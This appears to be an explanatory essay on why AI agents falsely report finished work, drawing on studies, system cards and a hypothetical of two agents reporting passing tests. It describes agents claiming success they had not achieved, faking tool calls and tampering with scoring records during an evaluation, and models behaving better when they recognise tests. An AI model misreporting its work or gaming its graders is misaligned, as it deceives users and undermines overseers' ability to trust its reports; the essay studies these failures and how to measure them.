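In one case, the policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. The database contained each supplier's country, but the agent searched each supplier's name for words such as "American" or "Northern". Its code ran without an error. In another case, an employee's days off had to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled them separately and claimed success.

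Ivanov and colleagues also blame training. Coding agents learn from tasks in which working code often means success, so they may treat the absence of error messages as evidence of success on other tasks. This explanation combines missing self-knowledge with missing training incentives. The agent lacks a usable sign of failure because training gave it little reason to look beyond error messages.

The explanation is plausible but untested. The study is small and gives no rate for false reports of success. A direct test would have Odoo warn an agent when it breaks a policy, then check whether the agent fixes or reports the problem. If agents still claimed success after the warnings, a lack of feedback couldn't be the whole explanation. The agent's instructions already included the rule about consecutive days, so the agent could have caught that error without a warning.

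Even an agent that reads the right text may not check it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a planted error, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form in some of its reports. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest that the model recognized a familiar proof and described that instead of the one in the file. If so, it made a false claim about its checking without having noticed any error to conceal.

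### Two agents that report passing tests

Suppose a shop's software miscalculates the discount on orders with more than one item, and a user asks two agents to fix it. Both make the same edit, which doesn't solve the problem. The existing tests cover only orders with a single item, so they would pass despite the bug.

Agent A never runs the tests but reports, "All tests pass." Agent B runs them, sees them pass, and reports, "All tests pass, and the bug is fixed."

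Agent A's statement happens to be true, but the agent had no basis for it. It is an overclaim by Smyth and colleagues' criterion, which depends on whether the agent did the work it reported. The agent could have seen from the record that it hadn't run the tests. It may have failed to consult the record, for example because reports on code changes often end with a sentence like this one. Or it may have registered that it hadn't run the tests and claimed that they passed because training rewarded reports of success.

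An experimenter could ask agent A which command ran the tests and what the output was. If the agent answers that it didn't run any, it can use the record when a question directs it there. Telling whether it had overlooked the gap or kept quiet about it would also require evidence from before the question, such as a probe applied just before the report. The experimenter could also show the model the same record but present it as another agent's work. If the model objected to the missing test run there but not in its own report, that would show an activation failure like the ones in Tsui's benchmark.

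Asking agent B the same question would produce an accurate answer but leave the bug undiscovered. The agent ran the tests and reported their result correctly, but falsely claimed that the bug was fixed. Missing self-knowledge better explains this error, because nothing in the record contradicts the claim. Rewarding agent B for admitting errors wouldn't help unless the reward also led it to examine what the tests covered.

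Training could still improve agent B's report by teaching it to say that the tests pass but don't cover orders with several items. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case. An agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real service, and the plug-in started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but it hung on the user's next try. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the successful test and said that it had not yet checked whether the plug-in would start with the real service.

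A grader that only ran the existing tests would give agents A and B the same score, and would score an honest agent no higher. The grader would have to inspect the record to penalize agent A, and it would need a test with several items to catch agent B's mistake.

### What developers train for

Smyth and colleagues suggest how such grading could lead to overclaims. When a task is easy, an agent that reports finishing it has usually finished it, so training may never distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. When a task is long and tedious, the work takes much more effort than the claim. If graders also prefer reports that sound complete, admitting a gap may lower the reward. The researchers didn't test whether this pressure causes overclaims.

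OpenAI reported that its earlier o3 model made false claims about its own actions. It attributed these claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but 94% of their incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' experiment were overclaims or omissions.

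The training may have worked as designed despite this result. A model may have learned to admit that a tool is missing without learning to admit that it stopped reading halfway through a long list.

Stronger evidence of deliberate deception comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records had also experimented with tampering. Ignorance is a poor explanation for forged records, but these agents were trying to game a test, which is very different from reviewing files for a user.

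### Falling rates and their causes

Developers now measure false claims of success before releasing a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 system cards, which describe the models' tests and risks, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a form of misbehaviour in coding work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in an automated audit, the model was less likely than previous ones to "falsely claim to have completed tasks" or to invent inputs. The card's executive summary gives no rate for either. It also says that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to state low-harm falsehoods. A general increase in honesty therefore can't explain the improvement in how it reports its work.

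OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including some from people trying to provoke unsafe answers. It also reports that Astra handles harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, more safely when working as an agent. These results are about harmful requests, so they don't show whether Astra makes fewer false claims of success.

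Models may also behave better because they recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that this limits its alignment results, and says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The news site Transformer quotes the testing organization Apollo saying that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, given how often it recognized tests.

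The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra improved most on tests resembling the Hugging Face incident. In one of them, compliance with harmful instructions from other agents fell from 52% to zero. In more realistic work, Astra still misbehaved a third to half as often as Sol. This could mean that OpenAI trained Astra on similar situations, that Astra recognized the tests, or that those problems were easier to fix.

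The choice of judge can also affect the measured rate. Another post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, notes that the models evaluating Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so they may share its assumptions about what counts as a problem. The same concern applies to Smyth and colleagues' use of a Claude judge, although the file records limit how much the judge could distort their results.

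*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. It also reports that, when the model broke rules, its activations sometimes contained signs of concealment that were absent from its written reasoning. This supports the idea that a model can have relevant information and not report it, but the summary doesn't connect these signs to false claims of finished work.

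A falling rate of false claims doesn't show whether a model has become more willing to admit failure or better at detecting it. The rate may also fall because agents finish more of their work. When Smyth and colleagues required the use of subagents, overclaims fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs, but the agents disclosed a smaller share of the remaining gaps in their work. A developer that published only the overclaim rates would seem to have made its agents more honest.

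To separate these causes, developers would have to report false claims as a share of unfinished jobs and count omissions as well as explicit overclaims. They would also have to report how often agents that had finished a job said they hadn't, since an agent could avoid every overclaim by always saying its work was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues don't give this figure, because they put every run that opened all the files into one category, whatever the agent reported.
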